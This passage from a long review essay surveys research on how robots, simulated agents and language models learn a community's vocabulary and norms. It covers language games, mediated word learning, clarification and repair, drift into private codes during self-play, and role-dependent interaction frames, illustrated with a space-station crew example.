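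2. The robot speaks. It prefers "stand" (0.6) to "horse" (0.5), but the fitter doesn't know "stand". The robot points to the trestle and takes 0.1 off "stand", and the fitter stores the new word at 0.5.
3. The fitter says "horse", and the robot points to the trestle. Both add 0.1 to "horse" and take 0.02 off "stand".

| | Robot's "horse" | Robot's "stand" | Fitter's "horse" | Fitter's "stand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
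| Start | None | 0.6 | 1 | None |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | None |
| After round 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After round 3 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |

The next time the robot needs the trestle, it will say "horse". By then the fitter also understands "stand", so either word would work between them. The penalty on competing words gradually removes one of the two words. Both agents follow the same rules, and the fitter's word is the one that remains only because past use has given it a high score.

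In one experiment that Beuls and Van Eecke report, groups of ten simulated agents started with no words and played a million games about pictures of geometric objects. After 50,000 games, they were communicating successfully about 90% of the time. Each agent was then using about 90 words, and the number fell to just over 50 as competing words fell out of use. On new pictures, the agents succeeded in 99.65% of games, and in 93.86% of games the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

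All ten agents were beginners, so there was no existing community for them to join. Beuls and Van Eecke state that a late arrival could learn an established vocabulary by the same rules. Their other experiment comes closer to testing this. In it, a tutor asks a learner English questions about pictures. The learner already has concepts such as "cube" and can perform basic operations such as filtering and counting. When it first hears "How many blocks are there?", it understands nothing, and the tutor tells it that the answer is 4. It then searches for a series of operations that gives 4 for this picture. Counting the cubes gives 4, but so does counting the red objects if there happen to be four. The learner stores its guess, and the score of a wrong guess falls when it gives incorrect answers for later pictures. After about 25,000 exchanges, the learner answered essentially every question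 correctly.

The same scores could help a robot decide whether to treat "Panel four is loose" as information or as a job. But in the games a failure comes immediately after the word, whereas a loose panel may cause trouble hours later, after dozens of other messages. The robot would then have to work out which message it had misinterpreted.

### The mediator and the robot dog

Steels calls the more experienced partner in a language game a mediator rather than a teacher, because the purpose of the exchange is usually practical. The mediator simplifies the situation, encourages the learner and acts on the result. If the mediator asks for a pen and the learner picks up a piece of paper, the mediator might say "No, not the paper, the pen" and point. The mediator then gets the pen, and the learner finds out what the word applies to. Neither needs to know which concepts the other has.

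Steels and Kaplan, in *AIBO's first words. The social learning of language and meaning*, tested how much a mediator contributes to learning. An enhanced version of Sony's AIBO robot dog had to learn the names of a red ball, a yellow puppet called Smiley and a toy imitation of itself called Poo-chi. The mediator told the robot to stand, which made it concentrate, then held up the ball and said "Look". Once the robot was watching the ball, the mediator said "ball". The robot asked "Ball?" to check that it had heard correctly, and the mediator said "Yes". In later games the mediator asked "What is it?" and either praised a correct answer or supplied the right name.

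The robot could not separate an object from its background, so it stored the colours of the whole view with the name. It named each new view after the most similar one in its memory. It could therefore learn from a single example, but it made mistakes when the lighting or background changed, until it had stored some views from the new conditions. Steels and Kaplan left out word scores to keep the conversation fast enough, though Steels's own account of the experiments includes them.

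Over four training sessions, the robot named objects correctly 80% to 85% of the time, even counting its early mistakes. Steels and Kaplan then let the robot wander among the objects while the mediator named whatever it seemed to be looking at. They collected 150 images this way and applied the same learning method to them.

| | Games with the mediator (one session) | Names called out as the robot wandered |
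|---|---|---|
| Poo-chi | 66% | 40% |
| Red ball | 92% | 84% |
| Smiley | 86% | 54% |
| All three | 82% | 59% |

The wandering robot had often turned away by the time it had processed an object's name, so it attached the name to a view of something else. The ball was least affected because it was red, and the robot had a built-in mechanism for tracking red things. In this experiment, the mediator seems to have helped mainly by making sure the robot was looking at the right object when it heard the name. A good recording of a crew could provide the same help if it showed what the speaker and listener were looking at.

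Steels and Kaplan also gave 164 images from the mediated games to a program that sorts them into groups without hearing any names. It found eight groups, which seemed to reflect lighting and background more than the objects. With one group assigned to each name, 30% of the images were in the right group. Giving every group its best name raised this to 47%. Steels and Kaplan conclude that learners do not form the right categories first and attach words to them later. The result supports this for a robot with such simple vision, but it is weak evidence about learning by watching, because someone who watches a community also hears its words.

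The method had trouble with more than about half a dozen objects. Comparing each view with everything in memory became too slow for conversation, and the comparisons became less reliable.

### Words with uncertain meanings

When a mediator points at a trestle and says "horse", the word might refer to its shape, its colour, its place by the wall or any combination of these. Sixty features can be combined in about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ ways, which is too many for learners that compare every possible lexicon, such as those simulated by Smith and colleagues.

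Wellens, Loetzsch and Steels (2008), in *Flexible Word Meaning in Embodied Agents*, avoid the list of possibilities by building the uncertainty into the meaning itself. When an agent learns a new word, it attaches all the features of the object that the other words in the message have not already expressed, each with a low score. To decide how well a word fits an object, it calculates

fit = (a × b − c × d) ÷ (total word score × number of object features)

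Here a is the sum of the word's scores for features that the object has, and c is the sum for features that it lacks. The object has b features that belong to the word's meaning and d that do not. Suppose the robot first heard "horse" for a tall, yellow trestle by the wall, and gave each feature a score of 0.5. A fitter now uses the word for a tall, yellow trestle in the middle of the floor. The fit is

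(1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) ÷ (1.5 × 3) = 0.33

which may well be enough for the robot to choose the right object. After each use, it raises the scores of features that matched and lowers the rest. Once "tall" and "yellow" have reached 0.8 and "by the wall" has fallen to 0.1, the same trestle has a fit of 0.61. A feature whose score falls to 0 drops out of the meaning. If the game fails, the listener adds features of the intended object to the words it heard, which makes their meanings more specific.

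Wellens and colleagues tested this with 25 simulated agents, using scenes that two humanoid robots had recorded from different positions. The robots often disagreed about an object's features because of the angle or the light. After 10,000 games, about 800 per agent, more than 80% of games succeeded, but the agents' meanings still differed greatly. Four agents connected the word "nuside" with between three and nine features, although the features they shared amounted roughly to "high and uniformly yellow". By 50,000 games, success had risen to 95% and the meanings had moved closer together. A newcomer that succeeds at most of its tasks may therefore still have a good deal to learn.

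### Working out words from the steps of a task

Tasks also follow an order, and a learner that knows it can often guess what an unfamiliar message means. Atencia and Schorlemmer, in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, imagine a seller who names a starting price and hears a reply in unknown words. The seller takes the reply as a counteroffer, because a buyer would normally make one at this point. If the buyer then walks away, the seller has evidence that the words were a refusal.

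Atencia and Schorlemmer's agents each follow a plan of the conversation with a fixed set of possible messages at every stage. A travel agent's software that expects a request for either a flight or a hotel has only two meanings to consider when a customer's software asks for "accommodation". An agent must also match requests with requests and statements with statements. If both agents reach the end of the conversation, each strengthens the matches it made. An agent treats two terms as unrelated if matching them never leads to both agents reaching the end.

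The agents can match requests with requests because each message has a label specifying its force. The robot on the space station gets no such label when it hears "Panel four is loose", but later steps of the job could help it. If the supervisor later asks "Is panel four done yet?", the question makes sense only if someone had a job to do, so the earlier remark must have been a request.

*Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) replaces the fixed sequence with rules about what may follow what. In its example, an English-speaking customer orders drinks from an Italian waiter. For each English word, the waiter gives every Italian word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Whenever the customer says that English word, the waiter multiplies each Italian word's weight by 1.3 if the rules would allow the Italian word at that point and by 0.7 if they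 would not, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

A simplified version has five Italian words: *birra* (beer), *vino* (wine), *acqua* (water), *media* (a pint) and *piccola* (a half pint). The waiter asks what the customer would like to drink, and the customer says "water". At this point the rules allow any drink but no size, because the waiter has not asked about size yet. On another evening the customer orders wine, which the waiter understands, and then says "water" again. The rules forbid ordering both beer and wine, and this version also forbids ordering the same drink twice, so only *acqua* remains.

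| Weight for "water" | *acqua* | *birra* | *vino* | *media* | *piccola* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the first order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| After the second order | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An early mistake can mislead the waiter. If it has taken "water" to mean *vino* and the customer then says "beer", the correct interpretation, *birra*, appears to break the rule against ordering both wine and beer. Chocron and Schorlemmer therefore designed a more careful method that reduces the weights of both interpretations when they conflict. The more confident the agent was in one, the more weight the other loses.

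They tested both methods on randomly generated tasks with a vocabulary of ten words. The table gives the number of conversations agents needed to score 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of an agent's matches that were right with the share of the right matches it had found.

| Rules per task | Simple method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not within 200 | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
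| 10 | 101 | 57 |
| 12 | 47 | 33 |

A newcomer learns faster when a task has more rules, because each rule eliminates some interpretations. It should therefore learn more from a tightly organized procedure, such as an inspection, than from a chat over lunch. The method works without any signal of success, but the newcomer must already know the procedure and the members must follow it. Crews often take shortcuts, and a learner that trusted the official procedure would draw wrong conclusions from them.

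### Imitating words and achieving goals

A robot that takes part in a task hears the members talk and sees whether its own efforts succeed. Zhu, Bisk and Neubig (2022), in *Simulated Language Learning from Communicative Goals and Linguistic Input*, separated these two sources of learning. Their learner was a neural network that started with no knowledge of English and described photographs. Its partner, a network already trained on human captions, tried to pick out the described photograph from several others. The partner did nothing if its confidence was too low, and it could respond to a poor description with a human caption.

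One version of the learner only imitated these captions. Another learned only from rewards, which were positive for a correct choice, negative for a wrong one, and slightly negative when the partner did nothing. A third version combined imitation and rewards. When the other photographs closely resembled the target, the partner chose correctly 59% of the time with the imitation-only learner and 74% with each of the other two. The reward-only learner took about 400,000 training steps before it began to improve quickly, while the combined learner improved from the start. Imitation also did most to make the descriptions fluent.

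The imitator had a handicap that a robot with good recordings would not have. Its partner didn't know which photograph was the target, so after a wrong guess it could supply a caption that accurately described the wrong one. The test also favoured the rewarded learners, because they were tested with the same partner they had trained with. A change of just 0.05 in the confidence the partner needed before choosing or giving feedback could turn the best result into failure.

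Xu, Ralston and colleagues simulated conversations between a parent and a child in *Wanting to be Understood*. The "child" was a language model with only 2.9 million parameters. They first trained it to predict the next word in about 725,000 words that real parents had said to babies up to a year old. It then talked to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which played the parent in some 200 scenes, such as exploring a box of fabrics and water beads. Gemini also rated each of the child's remarks from 0 to 100 for how understandable it was, and this rating was the reward for training the child with reinforcement learning.

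The ratings rose by about 0.003 points per training round, or roughly 12 points over 4,000 rounds. The child's remarks also became more like those of real children. Its knowledge of language structure barely changed:

| | Before the conversations | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Match between its word groups and parts of speech (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correct forms of invented words, such as "wugs" | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
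| Match between its word groups and categories such as animals and food (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Picking the odd one out of three words (33% by guessing) | 51% | 52% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for making oneself understood than for learning grammar or word meanings. Their measure of making oneself understood was generous, because the score that rose was the reward the model had trained on. GPT-4's ratings of 125 of the remarks agreed only moderately with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.57).

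Both studies are about learning to speak. A learner that gets better at achieving its goals by speaking does not necessarily get better at interpreting what others want from it, and neither study tested whether it does.

### What text can teach

Beuls and Van Eecke argue that machines should learn language as people do, by taking part in exchanges that have a purpose and a setting. If a colleague mentions that the lab door was locked this morning, you can infer that it usually isn't, because otherwise they would have had no reason to mention it. They think that models trained on text struggle with such inferences because text rarely shows why someone wrote it. They also blame this kind of training for made-up facts, absorbed prejudices and the need for enormous amounts of data. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion word fragments, whereas a person has heard about 200 million by the age of 20.

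Their own article contains part of the reply. They accept that language models have exceeded almost everyone's expectations and that simulated agents show no sign of comparable success. They also call the comparison between children's and models' data virtually meaningless, because a child gets much more than words from each exchange. Some philosophers and linguists they cite deny that a speaker needs communicative intentions or direct experience for its words to have meaning. Xu and colleagues' results also support this view, since the small model acquired its modest knowledge of grammar and word meaning before it talked to anyone. Much of the evidence for weak reasoning comes from models that were already old by 2024. Language models have improved enormously since then, partly through training that rewards them for good answers as well as for predicting text.

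The argument is mostly about learning a language from nothing, but a robot joining a crew may already have read many maintenance manuals. From these it could learn that people often report a fault to get it fixed, so a good first guess is that "Panel four is loose" is a request to fix the panel. It still needs recordings of this crew, or time working with it, to find out whether its members use the sentence that way.

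### How private codes develop

A serious drawback of rewarding success is that it favours whatever works between the agents practising, whether or not anyone else would understand it. Bancerek and Zubek (2023), in *The emergence of coordinative dialogue*, trained a simulated child and caregiver with a shared reward for keeping the child's six needs satisfied. Only the child could sense the needs, and only the caregiver could act on them. Each had three signals, which meant nothing at the start. The pair did much better with signals than without them, but the code they developed was entirely their own.

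An agent that starts out with the community's language can lose it in the same way. Let R be the reward that a speaker and a listener earn together, and let σ be any exchange of words, such as using "tock" for "bolt" and "bolt" for "tock". If the speaker makes the exchange and the listener reverses it, then

R(speaker with σ, listener with σ reversed) = R(speaker, listener)

In self-play, copies of an agent earn the same reward whichever code they use, so they have no incentive to keep the crew's. Both sides can change together, and small accidental changes may add up. The copies would still score well with one another, but a fitter who asked one of them for a bolt would get a tock.

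Practising with a partner that does not change limits this kind of drift, because the partner will not reverse the exchange, but it doesn't prevent every kind. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the partner stayed the same throughout, yet the learner that had only rewards came to rely on a few words, and its English became less fluent. Even the learner that also imitated captions stretched words such as "pizza" to cover things with a similar texture. The partner could still pick the right photograph, so the learner was not penalised for these habits. Children stretch words too, but they eventually have to talk to people who expect more precision.

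The usual remedy is to combine rewards with examples of how the community speaks. In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020), Ryan Lowe and colleagues found that agents did better when they learned from human data first and practised by self-play afterwards than when they did the reverse. Xu and colleagues' model followed the same order, with parents' speech before rewards. The Hanabi agents that practised with a penalty for departing from human-like play had a further safeguard, because the human games continued to influence them during practice. Zhu and colleagues' combined learner also trained on both at once, by maximizing

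imitation + λ × reward

where λ sets how much the reward counts. The best value they found was 0.01. This doesn't mean that imitation was a hundred times as important, because the two quantities are on different scales.

The private code can return if λ is too high, but if λ is too low the agent does little more than copy, which gave Zhu and colleagues' learner its worst results. The right balance also depends on how much the examples cover. A robot that practises overnight with copies of itself might keep the crew's words for every part in the recordings and still develop its own names for parts that no fitter mentioned.

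## Learning through correction, clarification and challenge

A robot may learn that it has invented its own name for a part when a fitter tells it that nobody calls the part that. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that whether the robot shares the crew's language at all depends on how it responds. On their view, a learner must be accountable to members as well as able to predict how they talk. It must notice when its usage conflicts with theirs, ask about the conflict, and then either change or defend its usage.

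### Why perception does not settle what a word means

DeVault, Oved and Stone (2006), in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*, argue for this view using COREF, a dialogue system that tries to get a person to pick out one of several shapes on a screen. In one session the target was a solid red rectangle, and COREF called it a square. The user asked if it meant a rectangle, and COREF answered no. When the user asked which square it meant, it replied "the square". The user then said there was no square. COREF ignored this and added that the square was solid.

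COREF counts a rectangle as a square if

length ÷ width ≤ 1 + ε

where ε is a tolerance for errors in measurement. Here the tolerance let in a shape that the user would never call a square. It is tempting to conclude that COREF doesn't mean square by "square" because it can't tell squares from other rectangles. DeVault and colleagues reject that diagnosis, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A test of whether a machine means something by a word must not fail people who plainly do mean something by it.
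2. People can mean something they cannot describe. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a speaker knows nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches. When this speaker points at a tree and asks "Is that an elm?", the question is still about elms.
3. People can mean something they cannot recognize. The same speaker could not pick out an elm by sight.
4. People can mean something they have never perceived. The speaker may never have seen an elm.
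5. Something other than the speaker's own beliefs and perceptions must therefore connect the word with elms. The speaker borrows the meaning from other people, who may have borrowed it in turn, and the chain ends with someone who has seen elms and knows them well.
6. Borrowing brings an obligation. The speaker has to go on treating what others say, and what it sees for itself, as evidence about what the word means.

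This coordination with the community has been called societal grounding. An agent that believes all elms are under 30 metres tall can still use "elm" to mean elm, but if an expert tells it that a 32.7-metre tree is an elm, it has to reconsider the belief. The dialogue system COREF failed because it did nothing when the user said there was no square, not because it was poor at recognising squares.

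The first four steps are persuasive, but the last is less secure. Someone who stubbornly insists that no elm is taller than 30 metres seems to be wrong about elms, and to be wrong about elms, they must mean elms. DeVault and colleagues come close to admitting this about COREF. They deny that it means square by "square", but near the end they suspect that its first remark was "understood and wrong", which it could hardly be if "square" meant nothing in particular.

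The account is useful to a learner mainly because it treats the community's meaning as a target outside the learner. If "square" simply meant whatever COREF's rule picks out, changing the rule would change the meaning, and COREF could never learn more about squares. An outside target also separates being right but misunderstood from being understood but wrong, a distinction that the scores in a language game miss. When the robot did not know the word "horse", the fitter took 0.1 off its own score for the word, although it had used the word exactly as the crew does. DeVault and colleagues object to such scoring because it does not separate the two kinds of failure.

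### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) draws a related distinction between norm conformance and norm participation. A program that captions photographs conforms by learning a regularity, which is to produce the words "there is a tiger" when given an image of one. People treat the same connection as a standard, so that someone who sees a tiger and wants to report it in English *ought* to say "there is a tiger". Speakers can offer such a standard as a reason, ask for it or challenge it, and this is what Schlangen means by participation.

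A challenge can take two forms. One is to deny that the standard applies, for example by pointing out that the animal has spots, so it must be a leopard. The other is to ask who says this is the standard. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Both sides knew which objects the word "tomato" applied to, so the dispute was over the standard for "vegetable". The Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables, although biologists would class them as fruit.

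In a 2021 talk, *From Language Processing to Language Use*, Schlangen imagined a security camera that sends a homeowner descriptions of the patio. It reports a house with a large window, and the owner thinks, "I wouldn't call that a large window," but has no way to discuss this with the camera. Schlangen wrote in 2022 that language systems could only conform. Current language models readily explain why they chose a word and respond when a user objects to it, so they at least appear to take part in such discussions.

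A robot might always interpret the crew's messages as the fitters do, yet be unable to explain its interpretations or contest a correction. Schlangen anticipates the objection that, if a system were accurate enough, repair would be unnecessary and nobody could tell conformance from participation. He replies that this assumes there is one correct set of norms for the system to learn from its data. There is probably no such set for a category like "weed".

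That reply gives a reason to doubt that such a robot could exist, but it leaves open what the robot would lack. By the measure of convergence, it would lack nothing, since it would match the crew on every message in every situation. Any correction from a fitter would be mistaken, so the robot would do well to ignore it. But if the robot stayed silent, a fitter who wrongly told it that "tock" excludes bolts would not learn of the error. If the crew disagreed about whether "tock" covers a new kind of rivet, there would be no right interpretation until they settled the matter, and the robot could not help them settle it.

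*On General Language Understanding* (2023) adds that people affected by a system's answer want to know why the system gave it and who will take responsibility if the reasons are poor. They can't learn either from the system's record, even if it is perfect. But a speaker can mean something by a word without being able to give reasons for using it. The speaker who asks about elms could justify calling a tree an elm only by referring to someone who knows, yet can still accept a correction. So responding to corrections seems essential in practice for bringing interpretations into line, while explaining and contesting them mostly help the rest of the community.

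### How a repair works

Repair is how speakers deal with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the standard classification, which sorts repairs by who points out the problem and who fixes it. A supervisor who says "Panel three, sorry, four is loose" does both. If a robot asks "Which panel?", the robot points out the problem and the supervisor fixes it. A fitter who corrects the supervisor by saying "You mean four" does both. A supervisor who can't remember the number may ask a fitter for it, in which case the supervisor points out the problem and the fitter fixes it.

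DeVault and colleagues describe how an improved COREF could have repaired the misunderstanding about the square. They had not built this version. The existing system already kept a stack of unfinished tasks and a list of facts that both sides had agreed on, and the repair would use both:

1. **Detecting trouble.** The user says that there is no square. This conflicts with COREF's belief that the solid object is a square. COREF puts a new task, settling the facts, on top of the stack and suspends the task of identifying the target.
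2. **Asking.** COREF asks whether the solid object isn't a square. The question tells the user exactly where the two of them disagree.
3. **Proposing.** The user answers no. In other conversations this step supplies a new description. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which has people and AI systems solve a puzzle together, gives the example of someone who asks "which red piece?" and learns that it is the one with three stripes.
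4. **Accepting.** COREF says "ok", removes the extra task from the stack and returns to the target, which it now calls "the solid one".
5. **Storing the result.** COREF lowers ε so that it will not make the same mistake again.

The last step is difficult because a single correction can remove an error without showing where the boundary lies. Suppose that ε is 0.5 and the rectangle is 1.3 times as long as it is wide. The correction shows that ε must be below 0.3. If COREF lowers it to 0.29, it will classify this rectangle correctly but will still call one with a ratio of 1.2 a square. COREF would need further corrections, or a good guess, to find the boundary.

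The robot that hears "Panel four is loose" has a similar problem. It could ask, "Do you want me to fasten it?" This question is efficient because it directly addresses the part of the interpretation that the robot has wrong, its plans (S). If the supervisor says yes, the robot knows to fasten panel four, but it still has to decide what to store. The answer could apply to this panel, to this supervisor's remarks, or to every such remark during assembly. The robot may need to ask a second question to find out which, because if it stores the broadest version, it will mistakenly fetch its toolbox at the log reading.

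Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, argue that making mistakes and recovering from them together is a key part of how people establish meaning. They cite research on one-year-olds who ask for a doll. If the adult misunderstands but happens to hand over the doll along with other toys, the child often picks it up and repeats "doll!" because the child still wants to be understood. A measure of task success alone would have missed the misunderstanding.

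Benotti and Blackburn show how two AI systems of the time failed at different steps. The text game AI Dungeon told a player that a purse held seven gold coins, then that it held 81. When the player asked how many there really were, the game moved on to a scene at an inn without acknowledging the problem. The chatbot BlenderBot acknowledged a correction but didn't store it. A user asked if it knew Blender, and explained that this didn't mean the 3D software. BlenderBot replied "Oh, I see", but two turns later it said that it liked using Blender to make 3D models.

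They conclude that designers should test how many mistakes a system fails to recover from, as well as how many it makes. They also want systems to reveal their limitations so that people can adapt. A person who mentions being colour-blind, for instance, will soon get descriptions that don't depend on colour. A new robot could similarly tell the crew which kinds of part it has never handled.

### Populations with and without questions

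Macura and Ginzburg (2006), in *Lexicon Convergence in a Population With and Without Metacommunication*, simulated what happens to a community's vocabulary when its members can ask what a word means. Forty agents wandered a grid containing 20 kinds of plant. They came from two groups that shared no words, so the community started with 40 words. When one agent saw another, it named a plant in view, using its highest-scoring word for that plant. Neither agent was told whether the hearer had understood.

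The hearers came in three types:

- Introspective agents never asked. On hearing a word, they raised its score for every plant they could see.
- Clarifying agents asked if the word was new, if they could see no plants, or if the plant they associated with the word was not in view. The speaker then pointed to the right plant, and the hearer raised the word's score for that plant only.
- Hybrid agents guessed like introspective agents when a word was new and there were plants in view, but asked if what they saw did not fit what they knew.

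Macura and Ginzburg also tested mixed populations, half introspective and half clarifying. In a single generation, each population came to share one lexicon, though introspective populations took considerably longer than the others. At one stage there were as many as 38 lexicons among the 40 agents, but these gradually merged. Clarifying and hybrid agents asked questions in about 45% of exchanges.

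The results changed when agents could die. Each lived for about 30,000 time steps, and then a newborn with no words replaced it. For about the first sixth of its life, the newborn followed its parent and learned by listening, without asking anything. After about 70 generations, the clarifying, hybrid and mixed populations had about 20 words for the 20 plants, while the introspective population had one word, which its members used for everything.

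A small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a robot hears "horse" ten times for the trestle, six of them with the cable drum also in view, and hears "drum" four times for the cable drum. If it raises a word's score for every object in view, "horse" scores 10 for the trestle and 6 for the cable drum, while "drum" scores only 4 for the cable drum. The robot understands "horse" correctly, because the trestle has the higher score. But when it needs a word for the cable drum, it chooses "horse", by 6 to 4. A newcomer that learns from this robot will hear "horse" for both objects, and common words will spread further with each generation.

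The simulation suggests that asking for clarification helps, but it does not isolate the effect of asking. As Macura and Ginzburg describe the rules, clarifying agents who didn't ask raised the score of one plant instead of every plant in view, as introspective agents did. This difference may explain some of the clarifying agents' advantage. Introspective populations also kept their vocabulary better when agents lived for 50,000 steps, so slow turnover can partly make up for a lack of questions.

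In a companion paper, *Acquiring words across generations*, Macura and Ginzburg doubled the number of plant types to 40. Mixed populations now also ended up with a single word, though more slowly than introspective ones. Having half the members ask questions was therefore not enough with a larger vocabulary. Clarifying and hybrid agents still shared between 80% and 95% of their word meanings. Going from 20 to 60 types lowered accuracy by about 20% even among clarifying agents, which asked more often as the number of types grew.

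### How often language models ask

The first systematic studies found that language models rarely learned by asking, although they would seem well placed to do so. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write what that person would say next at each point. Its replies were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6% of the turns it wrote for them and never in the other two settings.

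Part of the cause was training on people's or models' preferences between answers. In experiments with a smaller model, more of this training made the model worse at using such moves when humans did. In one of the data sets, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations from 11% of its turns to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but hardly improved their timing.

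In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with chatbots. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, as did human assistants in a comparison data set, while the chatbots' users asked in 6% of theirs. Users had to correct or rephrase more often with chatbots, in about 23% of their turns compared with 7% with human assistants, though the tasks were different. Problems also tended to continue. In one set of conversations, the chance that a user's message would address a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had done so.

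Shaikh and colleagues turned such conversations into a test with 1,740 requests, only some of which needed a question. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23%, below the 33% that guessing would have scored. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. A small Llama model reached 54% with help from a second program that predicted when the user would run into trouble and prompted the model to ask.

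Later models ask for clarification more often and more sensibly. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini asked for clarification in 6% of easy cases and 17% of hard ones, and it was less accurate on the cases it asked about. Qwen-7B, a small model, asked in fewer than 0.1% of cases. *ClarEval* (2026) gives coding agents ambiguous instructions, such as "organize" a list. An agent based on GPT-5 immediately asked whether this meant sorting the list. A weaker agent asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sorting order.

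Asking a good question helps only if the model can use the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models trained to decide whether to ask or to answer. They made the right decision about 94% of the time, but their final answers were right only about a third of the time, and around a fifth or less for ambiguous questions. Models can also mishandle corrections from users. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) gave five models unsolvable questions and then challenged their answers in three ways. Some models almost completely resisted justified corrections, while others gave in easily to unjustified ones. On a crew, the first kind would keep its mistakes, and the second would unlearn a correct interpretation whenever a fitter misspoke.

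Many of these models were small or old by late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The studies also look only at single conversations, so they do not test whether a model that asks what "organize" means will remember the answer in a later conversation.

### Whether learners need corrections

Sceptics can point out that learners often manage without correction, clarification or challenge. Andrew Smith's doctoral thesis (2003) describes simulated agents that came to communicate successfully without feedback, by inferring meanings from repeated use. Barr (2004) showed that "egocentric" agents could establish and keep conventions without common knowledge of them. Macura and Ginzburg's introspective agents also converged, provided that no agents died during the simulation.

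Corrections are not rare. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy* reports a survey of twelve languages in which someone started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Schlangen cites studies in which requests for clarification made up 4% to 5.8% of turns in conversations about a task, and one in which about half of infants' early attempts to communicate led to repair.

The complaint that corrections are ambiguous is harder to answer. If a robot brings a clamp and the fitter says "No", the robot may have misheard the word, misunderstood it or come at the wrong moment. The same survey found that repair takes much the same form whatever the trouble was, so the form gives few clues to the cause. Macura and Ginzburg note that most requests for clarification in human conversation concern what a word refers to or what someone said, so few of those 43 repairs are likely to concern whether a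 report was meant as a request.

A learner can reduce the ambiguity by asking a narrower question, such as "Wrong part?" This is an advantage over penalties that don't identify the mistake, and over noticing hours later that a panel is still loose. Some evidence also suggests that people rely on repair when they create conventions. In *Interaction for facilitating conventionalization*, pairs communicated combinations of nouns and verbs using only silent gestures. They developed systematic ways to tell similar combinations apart, and each pair's particular system emerged from its repairs.

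In most of the simulations without feedback, agents build a shared code rather than join a community that already has one. Observation may well teach a newcomer most of the common words, because they come up often enough to expose wrong guesses. Questions are more valuable for uncommon words and for remarks like "Panel four is loose", which a newcomer can misinterpret for weeks without noticing. But the robot will ask about such a remark only if it suspects that it has misunderstood, and it has little reason to suspect this when it knows every word.

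## Learning norms and roles from how the community responds

A robot that has misread "Panel four is loose" may learn of its mistake from how people treat it afterwards. The supervisor may repeat the remark more sharply, give the next job to someone else, or stop talking to the robot. These responses seldom reveal what the mistake was, so the robot has to work that out. The right interpretation can depend on who is speaking, so studying the words more closely won't be enough.

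Suppose a visitor touring the station notices the panel and says the same sentence. The fitters thank the visitor and go on laying cable, because visitors do not assign work. They take the sentence as a remark, although it was a request when the supervisor said it. The difference comes from the speakers' roles, which are positions in a group that carry permissions, responsibilities, and ways of speaking and being spoken to.

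### Roles as constraints

Werner writes that adopting a role "forms and constrains" an agent's whole state, which consists of its information (I), plans (S) and evaluations (V). A fitter's responsibilities rule out plans that ignore a reported fault, and an inspector who may not touch the panels must rule out plans to fasten one. When the supervisor says that panel four is loose, the fitter should plan to fasten it and the inspector should plan to record it, and both will have interpreted the remark correctly. Roles also affect information and evaluations. A supervisor needs to know where everyone is working, and a safety officer should value a careful job above a fast one. Werner adds that an agent can take on a role only if it has the abilities the role requires.

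This complicates the learner's target, because the crew may have a separate operator for each sentence for every combination of speaker's role and hearer's role. With four roles there are 16 combinations. The learner must also recognize which role someone is occupying at the moment, since a supervisor who mentions the panel over dinner may just be making conversation. Werner gives no procedure for learning norms or roles, or for learning a language.

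### Interaction frames

Rovatsos, Nickles and Weiss (2003), in *Interaction is Meaning*, propose that agents learn the meaning of a message from what usually happens after it. Their agents store this experience in interaction frames. A frame describes one type of encounter, including the courses it can take, the roles and relationships of the parties, the circumstances, and what the parties believe. The simplest version has three parts:

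F = (C, w, h)

C is the set of conditions under which the frame applies, which can include the parties' roles. The sequence of messages and actions is w, and h records how many encounters have reached each step of it. To predict what will follow, the agent selects the frames whose conditions currently hold and calculates

P(w′ | w) = number of times w led to w′ ÷ number of times w occurred

where w is now the encounter so far and w′ is a possible continuation.

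Suppose the robot has heard "Panel four is loose" 30 times. The supervisor said it 20 times, and a fitter fastened the panel on 18 of those occasions. Visitors said it 10 times, and a fitter fastened the panel once. A robot that ignores roles would expect a repair with a probability of 19/30, or 63%, whoever is speaking. If C includes the speaker's role, the robot would expect a repair 90% of the time after the supervisor's remark and 10% of the time after a visitor's.

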